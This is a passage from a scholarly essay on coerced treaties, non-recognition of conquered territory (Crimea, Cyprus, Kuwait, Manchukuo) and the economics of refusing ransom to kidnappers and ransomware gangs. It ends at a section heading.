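The Convention provides only a weak way to decide whether a treaty was coerced. Its procedure for challenging a treaty mentions only the treaty's parties. Lauterpacht's draft would have allowed any state to ask the International Court of Justice for a ruling, but the final text omits this. If the parties disagree, one of them can take the dispute to a conciliation commission, but the commission's report is only a recommendation, which the coercer can ignore. If a treaty were void only once this procedure was complete, the state that made the threat could in effect veto the finding of coercion.

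The International Court of Justice has compulsory jurisdiction over one kind of dispute, about whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. The ban on aggression is such a norm, so an outside state might try to bring a coerced treaty to court on that ground. Russia and Ukraine have both opted out of this jurisdiction unless every party to the case agrees.

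Rasmussen suggests a way around the opt-out. Suppose Ukraine cedes farmland under a coerced treaty and Russia sells grain grown there to a third country that has not opted out. A fourth country could challenge the sale, and the judges would have to consider whether Russia owned the land. The challenge might fail, because the Court often declines to decide a case that turns on the rights of a state that is not a party to it.

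In the meantime governments must decide for themselves. Urbanová treats voidness as automatic and thinks other states must refuse from the outset to recognise the coercer's gains. Rasmussen would let any state refuse immediately but would require refusal only after an authoritative ruling. This rule is less tidy, but it allows for honest doubt about the facts and makes it harder for a government to use an accusation of coercion as an excuse. Its weakness is that a few governments may recognise the gains before a ruling, making it easier for governments that were reluctant to go first to follow them.

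### Peace agreements since 1945

Rasmussen assembled 55 peace agreements from 41 conflicts that ended between 1945 and 2023 to find out whether states have respected the rule. Rasmussen started with the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars, and added 22 conflicts missing from it. An agreement counted if authorised representatives of states had signed a written text meant to end a conflict between them.

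Rasmussen then recorded who had used force unlawfully. In 22 cases, a body such as the Security Council or the International Court of Justice had already decided this. In 24 more, Rasmussen judged it by asking which state had first used force outside its recognised borders and whether that state had credibly been defending its own territory. Rasmussen left the rest unclassified.

Territory changed hands in practice, or de facto, in 38 of the 55 agreements. In 24 of these the legal title changed as well, a transfer de jure. The 24 legal transfers came about in four ways:

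- Boundary commissions or later adjudication decided 12.
- Treaties that redrew the borders of the defeated Axis powers accounted for 5.
- Newly independent states received territory in 4.
- Existing states transferred territory directly to one another in 3.

Rasmussen found no clear case, before the Russo-Ukrainian conflict, of a victim of unlawful force signing territory over to the aggressor. Three cases are arguable. Spain ceded land around Ifni to Morocco in 1958, and the Netherlands gave up western New Guinea under a 1962 agreement with Indonesia, but both recipients claimed to be recovering land that a colonial power had wrongly kept. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a neutral commission awarded disputed land to both, although a separate body later found that Eritrea had attacked unlawfully.

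The record is more mixed for other concessions. Four agreements arguably gave political or military advantages to the side that had broken the law. They include the Moscow Protocol, which the Soviet Union imposed on Czechoslovakia after invading it in 1968, and the two Minsk agreements that Ukraine made with Russia in 2014 and 2015.

Rasmussen does not infer from these figures that Article 52 caused the pattern. Wars of conquest became rarer after 1945 for several reasons, and the study has no matching sample of earlier treaties. Its definition also excludes agreements between an invader and a new government that replaced the one it had fought, although replacing a government is an obvious way to obtain a willing signature. Because the sample starts from armed conflicts, it would probably also miss the most successful coercion, in which the victim gives in to a threat before any fighting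 begins.

Peace treaties have also become scarce. Szalai reports that they ended nearly 90 per cent of wars by the early twentieth century, while Urbanová cites a count of only seven final agreements in wars between states since 1990, against 63 in civil wars. Tanisha Fazal argued in *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War* (2013) that states now avoid formal treaties partly because the growing body of law on the conduct of war discourages them from admitting they are at war. If so, coerced cessions may be missing from the record because states did not sign the treaties that would have contained them. There have also been no formal challenges to the 55 agreements under Article 52. No international body has invalidated any of them, and none of the signatory states has formally asked one to.

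### Does the rule prolong wars?

Burlamaqui's argument has reappeared in the debate over Ukraine. Joel Bella, writing in Völkerrechtsblog's *Peace Is Made in War* (2025), objects that if Ukraine cannot make valid concessions while Russia is attacking it, Russia alone decides when a lawful peace becomes possible. A ceasefire would not solve this, because Ukraine would still be negotiating under the threat of renewed war. Under such a rule, Ukrainians would have to keep fighting until they were strong enough to make peace without concessions.

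Bella also finds the rule paternalistic. Ukraine's constitution requires a referendum before the country can cede territory. If voters approved a cession, foreign lawyers would be telling them, in the name of their free consent, that they had not consented. On this view, Article 52 concerns how a state obtained a treaty, not what the treaty contains. Nacar (2026) takes the same position in *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer* and concludes that a cession after a war is not automatically void.

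Rasmussen replies that the rule never forbids peace, since a bare ceasefire is lawful and the aggressor must stop fighting in any case. Concessions may also fail to bring peace, as they did after Munich. Ukraine's concessions at Minsk did not prevent the full-scale invasion of 2022. Rasmussen also argues that an exception would teach other governments that conquest can succeed, and that they are now deterred partly by not knowing whether it can.

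These replies are more convincing for future victims than for the present one, whose attacker can no longer be deterred. The duty to stop fighting also does little for the victim when nobody can enforce it. The Minsk agreements show that one set of concessions failed, but not whether refusing them would have led to a better outcome.

Whether the rule saves lives overall depends on how many wars it prevents and how much longer it makes the others, and nobody has measured either. If it prevents one war in five, it reduces the total years of war as long as the remaining wars become less than 25 per cent longer. For example, ten wars of two years each and eight wars of two and a half years each both total 20 years. Rasmussen's data cannot show whether the rule meets this condition. The charge of paternalism is easier to answer, at least in part. A voter who would rather lose a province than a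 son is making a real choice, and so is a hostage's father who agrees to the captor's terms. Voiding such bargains is meant to make them worthless to whoever forces them on people.

### Ukraine, the minerals agreement and Iran

The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as aggression, and no one seriously disputes that Russia's use of force is unlawful. The dispute is over when a treaty counts as "procured by" that force. Rasmussen would void any treaty that gave Russia land, or bound Ukraine to neutrality or disarmament, in exchange for peace. *Red lines in a grey zone*, a 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, argues instead for Lauterpacht's test and would accept concessions if Ukraine had a meaningful part in setting the terms and could still refuse them. It also argues that inferring coercion from harsh terms alone is circular, and that Ukraine has in fact refused some terms.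 But a state that can refuse one demand may still accept the next only because it is being bombed.

Ukraine's own constitution is a separate obstacle, because it prohibits amendments during martial law and requires a referendum on territorial changes. Under Article 46 of the Convention, a treaty that openly violated these limits would be only voidable, and Ukraine would lose the right to cancel the treaty if it later accepted it.

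The Security Council might be able to validate a treaty that Article 52 would otherwise void. There is a loose precedent from 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authority and suspended the bombing on condition that Yugoslavia complied with an agreement to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. The Council endorsed the agreement the day after it was signed. Rasmussen accepts that the Council has this power but thinks it could not validate a formal annexation, because annexation violates a separate peremptory norm. Approval after the fact also weakens deterrence, because an aggressor with allies on the Council may expect it.

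The minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine raises the question of what counts as coercion by force under Article 52. In February 2025, American officials demanded half of Ukraine's rare earth minerals, and then revenues of up to $500 billion, as payment for past aid. Ukraine balked, and in March Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. In April, an article in Just Security argued that a resulting treaty could be void on either of two grounds. Cutting off a country that is fighting for its survival might be as grave as using armed force. Alternatively, the United States might be procuring the treaty through Russia's force, since Article 52 does not specify who must use the force.

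The first ground conflicts with the compromise of 1969, which deliberately left economic pressure to the declaration. The second would invalidate too many agreements. If exploiting somebody else's invasion voided a treaty, an invaded country could hardly sign a binding loan or arms contract on unfavourable terms, and lenders would stay away. The position resembles that of the swimmer whose rescuer names an outrageous price. It would be different if Russia had attacked to make Ukraine sign with the Americans, because the force would then have been used to obtain the treaty. On 30 April 2025 the American and Ukrainian governments signed an agreement that created a joint investment fund and did not require Ukraine to repay past aid, so its terms were milder than those that had prompted the complaint.

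In the dispute with Iran, the threats are military and explicitly linked to a treaty. *Bombs for Bargains*, a post by Najandimanesh, a law professor in Tehran, recounts the American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February 2026, the ceasefire and naval blockade that followed, and American warnings that refineries, bridges and power plants could be next if Iran rejected a deal. Najandimanesh asks whether unlawful force had a "decisive influence" on consent, and treats the warnings as evidence that force had become part of the bargaining. Iceland did not give the Court this kind of evidence in 1973.

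The harder question is whether the force was unlawful, and Najandimanesh gives it little attention. Washington would presumably plead self-defence, and lawyers disagree about how far a state may act against a threat that has not yet become an attack. At the beginning of July 2026 the two governments had only a preliminary framework and a 60-day period for negotiating a final settlement, so there was not yet a treaty to void. If they conclude one, Iran's government may be the least likely to call it coerced, because doing so would risk restarting the war it had signed the treaty to end.

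## Refusing to recognise territory taken by force

A conqueror can annex land under its own law, or install a client government to run it, without any treaty for Article 52 to void. Outside states can still refuse to recognise the conquest, and can apply that refusal in their courts, customs offices and embassies, whether or not the victim has signed anything.

Refusing to recognise conquests changes the coercer's calculation in a way that voiding a treaty cannot. Suppose a war to take a province would certainly succeed, but the invader would lose 9 in fighting it. As in the earlier example, holding the land is worth 4 and a title that others respect is worth another 6. If outsiders recognise the conquest, the invader has a net gain of 1, so it wants to invade and its threat is believable without a binding commitment. If they refuse, it has a net loss of 5. It would then rather not carry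 out its threat, and has to find a way to bind itself before the victim will take the threat seriously.

### From a telegram to a general duty

The modern practice began with a telegram from Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, on 7 January 1932, just after Japanese troops had destroyed the last Chinese administration in southern Manchuria. Stimson (1932), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any agreement between them that impaired American treaty rights in China, including the "open door" policy of equal access for foreign trade. It would also not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the Paris Pact. Only this second refusal could serve as a rule for other countries, and the UN's lawyers left out the American treaty rights when they later quoted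 the note as the origin of the duty of non-recognition.

Stimson chose non-recognition partly because it required neither military force nor economic sanctions. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the crisis, few Americans thought their interests in Manchuria justified military action, and the Depression left little support for sanctions.

On 11 March 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations turned the American policy into an obligation, declaring it "incumbent upon the members" not to recognise gains made in breach of the Covenant or the Pact. It also said that a settlement reached under military pressure would be contrary to the spirit of the Covenant. Rasmussen describes the declaration as the first time a body speaking for the international community had derived a duty of non-recognition from the ban on force. In February 1933 the League of Nations (1933) recorded that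 its members intended to take no "isolated action" over Manchuria and to keep acting together. A government that refuses recognition alone loses trade to its rivals, so it has reason to want assurance that others will do the same.

The most detailed account of what the duty requires comes from a case that did not involve conquest. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League mandate, and stayed after the UN had ended the mandate. In 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. The International Court of Justice (1971) advised, by 11 votes to 4, that UN members had to recognise this illegality and could not support the occupation. They had to:

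- make no treaties with South Africa that purported to cover Namibia, and stop applying existing ones that involved active cooperation between governments;
- send no consuls to the territory and withdraw any already there;
- avoid economic dealings that might entrench South Africa's authority.

The Court said that non-recognition should not deprive the inhabitants of the benefits of international cooperation, so other countries could still accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages. It also conceded that declaring a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it".

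The International Law Commission made the duty general in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 40 defines a serious breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, as one that is gross or systematic. Under Article 41, all states must cooperate to end such a breach, and must not recognise the result as lawful or help maintain it. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the ban on recognition also covers acts that imply it. The Commission considered non-recognition the minimum response, but was unsure whether existing law obliged states to cooperate in ending the breach.

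According to the commentary, even if the wrongdoer induces the injured state to recognise its loss, other states must still refuse to recognise it, because the breach concerns everyone. A coercer therefore cannot obtain good title by putting more pressure on its victim. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often cite them, and the International Criminal Court has called non-recognition of certain serious breaches a general principle of law.

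The duty of non-recognition has limits. The International Court of Justice held that a court can grant a state immunity from being sued without recognising that state's actions as lawful. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal hearing Ukraine's claims about the waters around Crimea noted the duty but found that the General Assembly's resolutions did not stop it from acknowledging that a dispute over Crimea's status existed.

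### What the conqueror loses

When other states refuse to recognise a conquest, the conqueror first loses legal title, including title to debts owed to the conquered government. Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, and its exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, sued a British cable company for money it owed his government. He won at first, because Britain still regarded him as the lawful sovereign. Before the appeal, Britain recognised the King of Italy as Emperor of Ethiopia. In December 1938, more than two years after the conquest, the appeal judges held that the debt now belonged to Italy because of that recognition.

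Courts apply the same test to property that moves abroad. Iraq took ten aircraft from Kuwait Airways in 1990 and transferred them to its own airline by decree. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to give effect to the decree because it was a flagrant breach of international law, so Kuwait Airways could claim damages.

Non-recognition makes investors wary, because a buyer wants a title that banks and courts elsewhere will accept. Northern Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974, is the best-known example. A British couple, the Orams, built a villa there on land belonging to a displaced Greek Cypriot, Meletis Apostolides. A court in the government-controlled south ordered them to demolish it and pay compensation. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that English courts had to enforce this judgment, which put the couple's property in England at risk. Anyone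 thinking of buying a cheap villa in the north then had to consider the same risk.

Exporters in unrecognised territory lose trade preferences because customs officers need a certificate from an authority they recognise. In 1994 the European Court of Justice held that member states could not accept certificates issued by the Turkish Cypriot authorities for citrus fruit and potatoes. The growers lost the low tariffs that applied to Cypriot produce under an agreement with the European Community.

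Air links depend on legal title to the territory because the Chicago Convention of 1944 gives each state control of the airspace above its territory. The government of Cyprus has not opened Ercan airport in the north to international traffic, so flights there go through Turkey. In 2009 and again in 2010, the English courts refused a Turkish Cypriot airline permission for direct flights from Britain.

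Residents also have trouble with passports. In 1933 a League committee advised members not to treat passports from Manchukuo, the state that Japan had set up in Manchuria, as valid. The European Union decided in 2022 not to accept Russian passports issued in occupied parts of Ukraine and Georgia. Residents can usually travel on another country's papers, if they have or can get them.

Even without title, the conqueror is legally responsible for what it does in the territory. The Court said in the Namibia opinion that a state's liability depends on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty". Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who had lost access to her land, won compensation from Turkey at the European Court of Human Rights, and Turkey paid her in 2003. In 2014 the same court ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus €90 million for relatives of missing people and for Greek Cypriots living in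 the Karpas peninsula. In 2023 arbitrators in The Hague awarded the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz about $5 billion for assets that Russia had seized in Crimea. Such sums are slow to collect because state property is often immune from seizure.

How much non-recognition hurts depends on what the conqueror wants the land for. Orchards and beach hotels need foreign customers, but a naval base does not, and Crimea's main military value to Russia is the port of Sevastopol. In the terms of the earlier example, the title might be worth 6 out of 10 for orchards and hotels and hardly anything for a naval base. The people hurt most may also have had no say in the conquest, like a Turkish Cypriot potato grower who loses a tariff preference but cannot order the Turkish army to leave.

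### Manchukuo, the Baltic states, Cyprus, Kuwait and Crimea

| Territory | Who recognised the change | What else outsiders did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchukuo, 1932–45 | Japan and El Salvador, later Italy, Germany and others | Little | Collapsed when Japan lost the war |
| Baltic states, 1940–91 | The Soviet bloc and a few others, including Sweden | Some kept Baltic diplomats accredited and froze Baltic assets | Independence in 1991 |
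| Northern Cyprus, since 1974 | Turkey alone recognises the state declared there in 1983 | Restricted trade and flights | Cyprus is still divided |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Nobody | Imposed an embargo, then went to war | Iraq expelled after seven months |
| Crimea, since 2014 | A few of Russia's partners | Imposed sanctions, and armed Ukraine | Russia still holds it |

Japan largely ignored the American policy and continued its expansion, according to EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine*. It withdrew from the League rather than give up Manchuria. Other governments did business with Manchukuo without formally recognising it. The Soviet Union, for example, sold Manchukuo its share of the region's main railway in 1935.

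In July 1940, as the Soviet Union was absorbing Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the American diplomat Sumner Welles announced that the United States would not accept the change. The United States kept to this position for half a century, and Baltic legations stayed open in Washington. The policy did not bring about independence, which came only as the Soviet Union fell apart. But it meant that in 1991 the three countries could resume an existence that many governments had never considered ended, instead of asking for recognition as new states. They could also deny that they had inherited Soviet debts. This continuity harmed many Soviet-era settlers, who were left stateless because Estonia and Latvia gave citizenship automatically only to pre-war citizens and their descendants.

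Kuwait is the only one of the five where outsiders reversed the conquest quickly. A week after the invasion, the Security Council declared the annexation "null and void", and according to the United Nations commentary, no state recognised it. The United States and its allies also froze Kuwait's large foreign investments to keep Iraq from seizing them. Despite these measures, Iraq stayed until a coalition army drove it out. Unanimous non-recognition may have made the coalition easier to assemble, since no other state disputed whose land it was.

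Crimea lies between these extremes. On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's borders and call on states not to recognise the change in Crimea's status. In 2018 the United States issued a declaration on Crimea openly modelled on Welles's. Russia kept the peninsula and in 2022 used it as a base for invading the rest of Ukraine.

These cases are a poor guide to how well the rule deters conquest, because each is a conquest the rule failed to deter. The table leaves out any government that considered seizing a province but held back because it expected that other states would never recognise its title. Evidence about deterrence has to come from how often states attempt conquest.

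### Did conquest decline, and why?

In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), Mark Zacher found that about 80 per cent of wars over territory from 1648 to the end of the Second World War led to some redistribution of land, compared with 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent, from 1946 to 2000. He dated the last major successful seizure of territory to 1976, when Morocco absorbed Western Sahara.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts roughly 66 states that ceased to exist after 1816. About 50 ended violently, nearly all of them before 1945. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. After 1945 powerful states still invaded weaker ones, but tended to replace their governments instead of annexing them. If the norm against conquest caused this shift, part of its effect was to change how states dominate their neighbours.

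In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro counted about 1.21 conquests a year between 1816 and 1928, and 0.26 a year after 1948. The average area seized each year fell from about 295,000 square kilometres, about 11 times the area of Crimea, to about 15,000. An average state's annual risk of losing territory to a conqueror fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent, or from about once in 75 years to about once in 590.

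Dan Altman challenged part of this account in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). Attempts to conquer whole states did become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied large areas, whereas afterwards they more often seized a small area, preferably one with no garrison or inhabitants, and hoped the victim would not go to war over it. A study limited to wars will miss the seizures that succeed in this way.

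Altman's earlier article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) identifies 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat induced a state to hand over territory. The count may have missed private threats, but the ratio suggests that a state wanting a strip of land seldom issues an ultimatum. By occupying the strip first, it leaves the victim to decide whether to start a war, and so gains the advantage of Schelling's "last clear chance" without making a threat.

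That conquest on a large scale declined is therefore fairly certain, but several things besides the norm changed at about the same time.

Nuclear weapons may deter invasions of states that have them or have a nuclear ally, but they don't explain why most other states also kept their borders. They don't reliably prevent small seizures either. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Pakistani troops occupied heights on India's side of the line at Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons.

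Trade and modern industry make territory less valuable, since a country can buy what it once had to conquer, and skilled workers can leave after a conquest. But land with oil or minerals is still worth seizing, as Iraq judged when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Many of the states whose borders have held since 1945 are poor and depend on such resources.

The United States reversed the annexation of Kuwait and protected dozens of allies. But conquest was also rare in Africa, where it guaranteed few borders. African governments had agreed in 1964 to keep the frontiers they had at independence, because almost all of them had a neighbour that could claim some of their territory.

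The norm explains the African case better than the other explanations do, and it fits Fazal's finding that invaders stopped annexing even where they easily could have. Its main weakness is timing, since the Paris Pact and the Stimson doctrine both preceded the conquests of the 1930s. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors gave nearly all of that land back after 1945, and that a law can take a generation to work. Altman's findings fit at least as well with the explanation that states mainly fear war and will take land whenever they think they can do so without one. None of the four counts separates the effect of non-recognition from that of the broader ban on force.

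### Ukraine's occupied land in late 2026

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine. At the end of November, Russia was still demanding a peace deal that would legitimise its control of four mainland regions, though Ukraine holds parts of them (Newsweek: Cook, 2026, *Zelensky Says He Is Making a 'Very Big Compromise' to Putin*). Most of the world does not recognise Russia's claim to these regions or to Crimea.

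American proposals have tested this position. A 28-point draft in November 2025 would have had the United States and others recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian. That wording accepts Russian control without saying that Russia owns the territory, although Article 41 also forbids acts that merely imply recognition. Another proposal emerged in November 2026, shortly before talks in Abu Dhabi. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026) relays a report in The Economist that American negotiators had suggested moving the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Russia could then announce that it had captured both in full, while Ukraine kept the cities it still held.

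Ukraine rejected a U.S. proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk. A source close to its negotiators said it would recognise the occupation "neither de facto nor de jure", according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). The talks of 10 and 11 November, the first in nine months, brought agreement in principle on exchanging prisoners but no visible progress on territory.

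Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has been more flexible about who controls the land than about who owns it. He offered to freeze the war along the present front line, which he called a "very big compromise". He also said that Washington had asked for the first time whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) in return for NATO membership. h.ua's Ukrainian news digest *Зеленський* (2026) reports that he was willing to put a withdrawal to public discussion if allies confirmed their security guarantees. But 24 Канал's *Ми не готові зробити Путіну такий подарунок* (2026) quotes an interview in which he refused legal and official recognition of Russian ownership, calling it a gift to Putin that Ukraine was not ready to make.

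Russia's demand for recognition is some of the best evidence that recognition is worth having. Russia already holds most of the land it claims, yet it has made legal acceptance of its claims a condition of peace. This may be partly because it wants the territory it has failed to capture, and because its constitution has listed the four regions as Russian since 2022. Putin has also denied that there is anything to concede. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) reports that he called the land "the territory of historical Russia" in October.

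It is less clear what the United States will do. Keith Kellogg, a former envoy for Ukraine, said in August that Washington would not recognise the four regions or Crimea as Russian, according to RuNews24.ru's *Экс-советник Трампа огласил позицию США по Донбассу и Крыму* (2026). He had left the government by then, so he could not commit it to that position.

### When one powerful state recognises a conquest

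The United States has broken the norm it helped to found. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its law there in 1981. The Security Council, with American support, declared the extension null and void. In March 2019 President Trump recognised the Golan as part of Israel. In December 2020 he recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara as part of a deal in which Morocco resumed relations with Israel. Other governments imposed no serious penalty on the United States for either decision.

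Other states then responded differently to the two cases. All 14 other members of the Security Council distanced themselves from the decision on the Golan, and European countries went on treating it as occupied. On Western Sahara, Israel followed the United States in 2023 and France moved close to the US position in 2024. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for talks. But in 2024 the European Court of Justice struck down the extension of European trade and fishing agreements with Morocco to the territory, because its people had not consented.

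The US position was probably not the only reason for the shift over Western Sahara. France had long been sympathetic to Morocco, and many governments had come to believe that the independence referendum the UN promised in 1991 was impossible. The Golan, by contrast, belonged to a UN member state, and few governments already wanted to change their position on it.

The earlier example gives some idea of how much such a break matters. With no recognition at all, the invader's threshold is 0.56, the same as for a treaty that every outsider treats as void. If one powerful state accounts for a quarter of the value of a good title, or 1.5 of the 6, its recognition of the conquest reduces the invader's loss from war from 5 to 3.5, raises its gain from a concession from 4 to 5.5, and lowers the threshold to 0.39. This seriously weakens the obstacle, though most of it remains. If other states follow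 until they restore 5 of the 6, the invader breaks even on the war without any concession from the victim.

The effect of refusing recognition therefore depends largely on whether other states also refuse, and on whether a would-be conqueror expects them to. Ethiopia is the worst precedent. The League condemned Italy's invasion and imposed sanctions, but once Britain and France decided they needed Italy's goodwill against Germany, most members accepted the conquest within about two years. Britain later withdrew its recognition, after Italy entered the war in 1940, and Haile Selassie returned to Addis Ababa in May 1941 behind British and Ethiopian troops.

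## Agreements not to pay ransom, and those who pay anyway

Other states can make a conquest less valuable by refusing to recognise it, because the conqueror wants their trade and recognition in their courts. A kidnapper paid in cash or a hacker paid in bitcoin needs much less from outsiders, so communities have concentrated on trying to prevent payment through pledges, bans and frozen bank accounts.

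### Why paying suits one victim and hurts the rest

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, lock or steal its files, and demand money to restore them or keep them secret. Suppose a gang demands a ransom of R = 100, and each attack costs it k = 10 whether or not the victim pays. A company that refuses loses 300 in idle staff and repairs, so it saves 200 by paying. If a share p of victims pay, the average attack brings in pR, so attacks are profitable when pR exceeds k. This is a simpler version of the coercer's threshold in the first section.

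| Share of victims who refuse | Average income per attack | Profit per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 85% | 15 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 5 | −5 |

The gang still makes money even if 85 per cent of victims refuse to pay. Real gangs' costs vary, so a rise in refusals from 50 to 85 per cent would drive some of them out of business, but the most efficient would carry on.

One payment of 100 also covers the cost of ten more attacks. If the gang spends the money on those attacks and 15 per cent of the new victims pay, the ten organisations together lose 2,700 on average. The company that paid has saved 200 and bears none of that loss unless the gang attacks it again.

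Now suppose a government bans payment by one in five potential victims, and 15 per cent of the others still pay. If the gang can tell which organisations the ban covers, it attacks only the others, at the same profit of 5 per attack. The ban protects the organisations it covers, but the number of attacks need not fall. If the gang can't tell, the average payment rate falls from 15 to 12 per cent. Attacks still yield a profit of 2, so the gang goes on attacking everyone, including organisations that are forbidden to pay. When attackers can't tell who is covered, a ban has to cover more than a third of their targets to deter them, and it then protects everyone.

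### Selten's kidnapping game

The German economist Reinhard Selten, who later won the Nobel Prize, analysed a single kidnapping in *A Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1977). The game runs as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if so, demands a ransom D.
2. The family offers C, which can be anything up to D.
3. The kidnapper may lose control and kill the hostage, with probability a(1 − C/D), where a is between 0 and 1. An offer of the full ransom removes this danger, and an offer of nothing leaves it at a.
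4. A kidnapper who keeps control chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage.
5. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q. A kidnapper caught after a release loses the ransom, which goes back to the family, and suffers a punishment x. The punishment for killing is at least as severe.

At step 4 a calculating kidnapper always releases the hostage, since killing brings no money and a punishment no lighter. The family pays only because the kidnapper might not be calculating. If the hostage's death would cost the family w, the kidnapper's best demand is

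D = [a/(1 + a)] × [w/(1 − q)],

and the family does best to pay it in full. The kidnapper gains aw/(1 + a) − qx on average.

With a = 0.5, w = 300 and q = 0.25, the demand is about 133, and the kidnapper collects 100 on average before punishment. The punishment must exceed 400 to deter the crime. Better policing raises the demand because the family is more likely to get its money back, but it doesn't raise the kidnapper's average takings.

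The family in Selten's kidnapping game has no reason to refuse to pay, because the game has no later victims whom a refusal might protect. A rule against paying has to come from outside the family, and the family will want to break it.

The kidnapper's skill in setting a price also matters. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) treats the ransom as a bargaining problem and finds that criminals gain by making one demand and committing not to negotiate. In theory that demand can be almost as much as the victim would be willing to pay, but people often reject offers they consider unfair, so a prudent criminal would ask for less. Gangs seem to be poor at committing not to negotiate. In the security company Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 51 per cent of the organisations that paid had negotiated a lower price.

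### Governments that promised not to pay kidnappers

In June 2013 the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, rejected ransom payments to terrorists and urged companies to do the same. In January 2014 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2133, which called on states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions and to secure the safe release of hostages. Neither the G8 statement nor the resolution set a penalty for paying. In July 2014 Rukmini Callimachi reported in The New York Times that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had taken at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, mostly from European governments, which denied paying.

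Hostages suffered when their countries refused to pay. In 2014 Islamic State freed several continental European hostages, reportedly for ransom, and killed Americans and Britons it had held with them. The next year the Obama administration said it would not prosecute American families who tried to pay.

Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler tested the argument for refusing in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016). They sorted countries into three groups by how often each made concessions, and counted kidnappings over time. Their statistical model allowed the average rate of kidnapping to change at dates they did not choose in advance. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

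Governments did not make concessions at random, so part of the increase may have come from places where kidnapping was becoming easier anyway. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a New America study of nearly 1,200 kidnapped Westerners, found that citizens of countries that paid were not kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. Jihadist groups freed about four in five of their hostages from European Union countries but only one in four of the Americans.

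The two studies are compatible because kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the nationality later. Ransoms can then encourage kidnapping in general, while a government's refusal to pay gives its own citizens no special protection. This is the model's case of a ban whose members kidnappers cannot recognise, and which has too few members to deter them.

Italy went further than a pledge with a 1991 law that required prosecutors to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close relatives, though they could authorise a controlled payment to help trace the gang. A family with a frozen account can truthfully tell the kidnapper that it cannot pay, which is much more convincing than saying it won't. Kidnappings became rare during the 1990s, but they had peaked in the late 1970s at about 75 a year, so the law cannot explain most of the decline. Police had become better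 at catching the gangs, and drugs offered criminals an easier income. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police until they had paid.

### Insurers who haggle

*Kidnap* (2019), by the political economist Anja Shortland, describes a different approach. Companies that send staff to dangerous places buy kidnap insurance from a small group of insurers, most of them connected with Lloyd's of London. These insurers expect to pay ransoms, but they know that paying a large one quickly raises the ransom for the next hostage, whom they may also insure.

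Kidnap insurers send in a professional negotiator, who starts with a low offer and raises it in shrinking steps so that the kidnappers conclude the money is running out. The policy reimburses the ransom afterwards instead of supplying cash up front, and the client must keep the policy secret. An insurer that let clients overpay would raise costs for its competitors, who can shut it out of the business they share.

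In the model, this lowers R instead of p. If every victim paid but negotiators held the price to 9, kidnapping at a cost of 10 would lose money. If they could only hold it to 20, the kidnapper would make a profit of 10, twice as much as when 85 per cent of victims refuse a demand for 100. Haggling deters kidnapping only if it brings the price close to the kidnapper's costs. More dependably, it keeps ransoms stable and brings most hostages home.

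It also needs patience. Shipowners who lost money every day that Somali pirates held a vessel tended to settle fast, and ransoms rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. A company whose computers are down is under similar pressure to settle, and the cyber insurance market is larger and less close-knit than the one for kidnap insurance. Trent (2026), in the opinion piece *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, argues that insurers and quiet payments now keep the crime going. But insurers also demand better security from their clients, which raises k. Nobody seems to have established which effect is larger.

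### A pledge for governments and bans in three states

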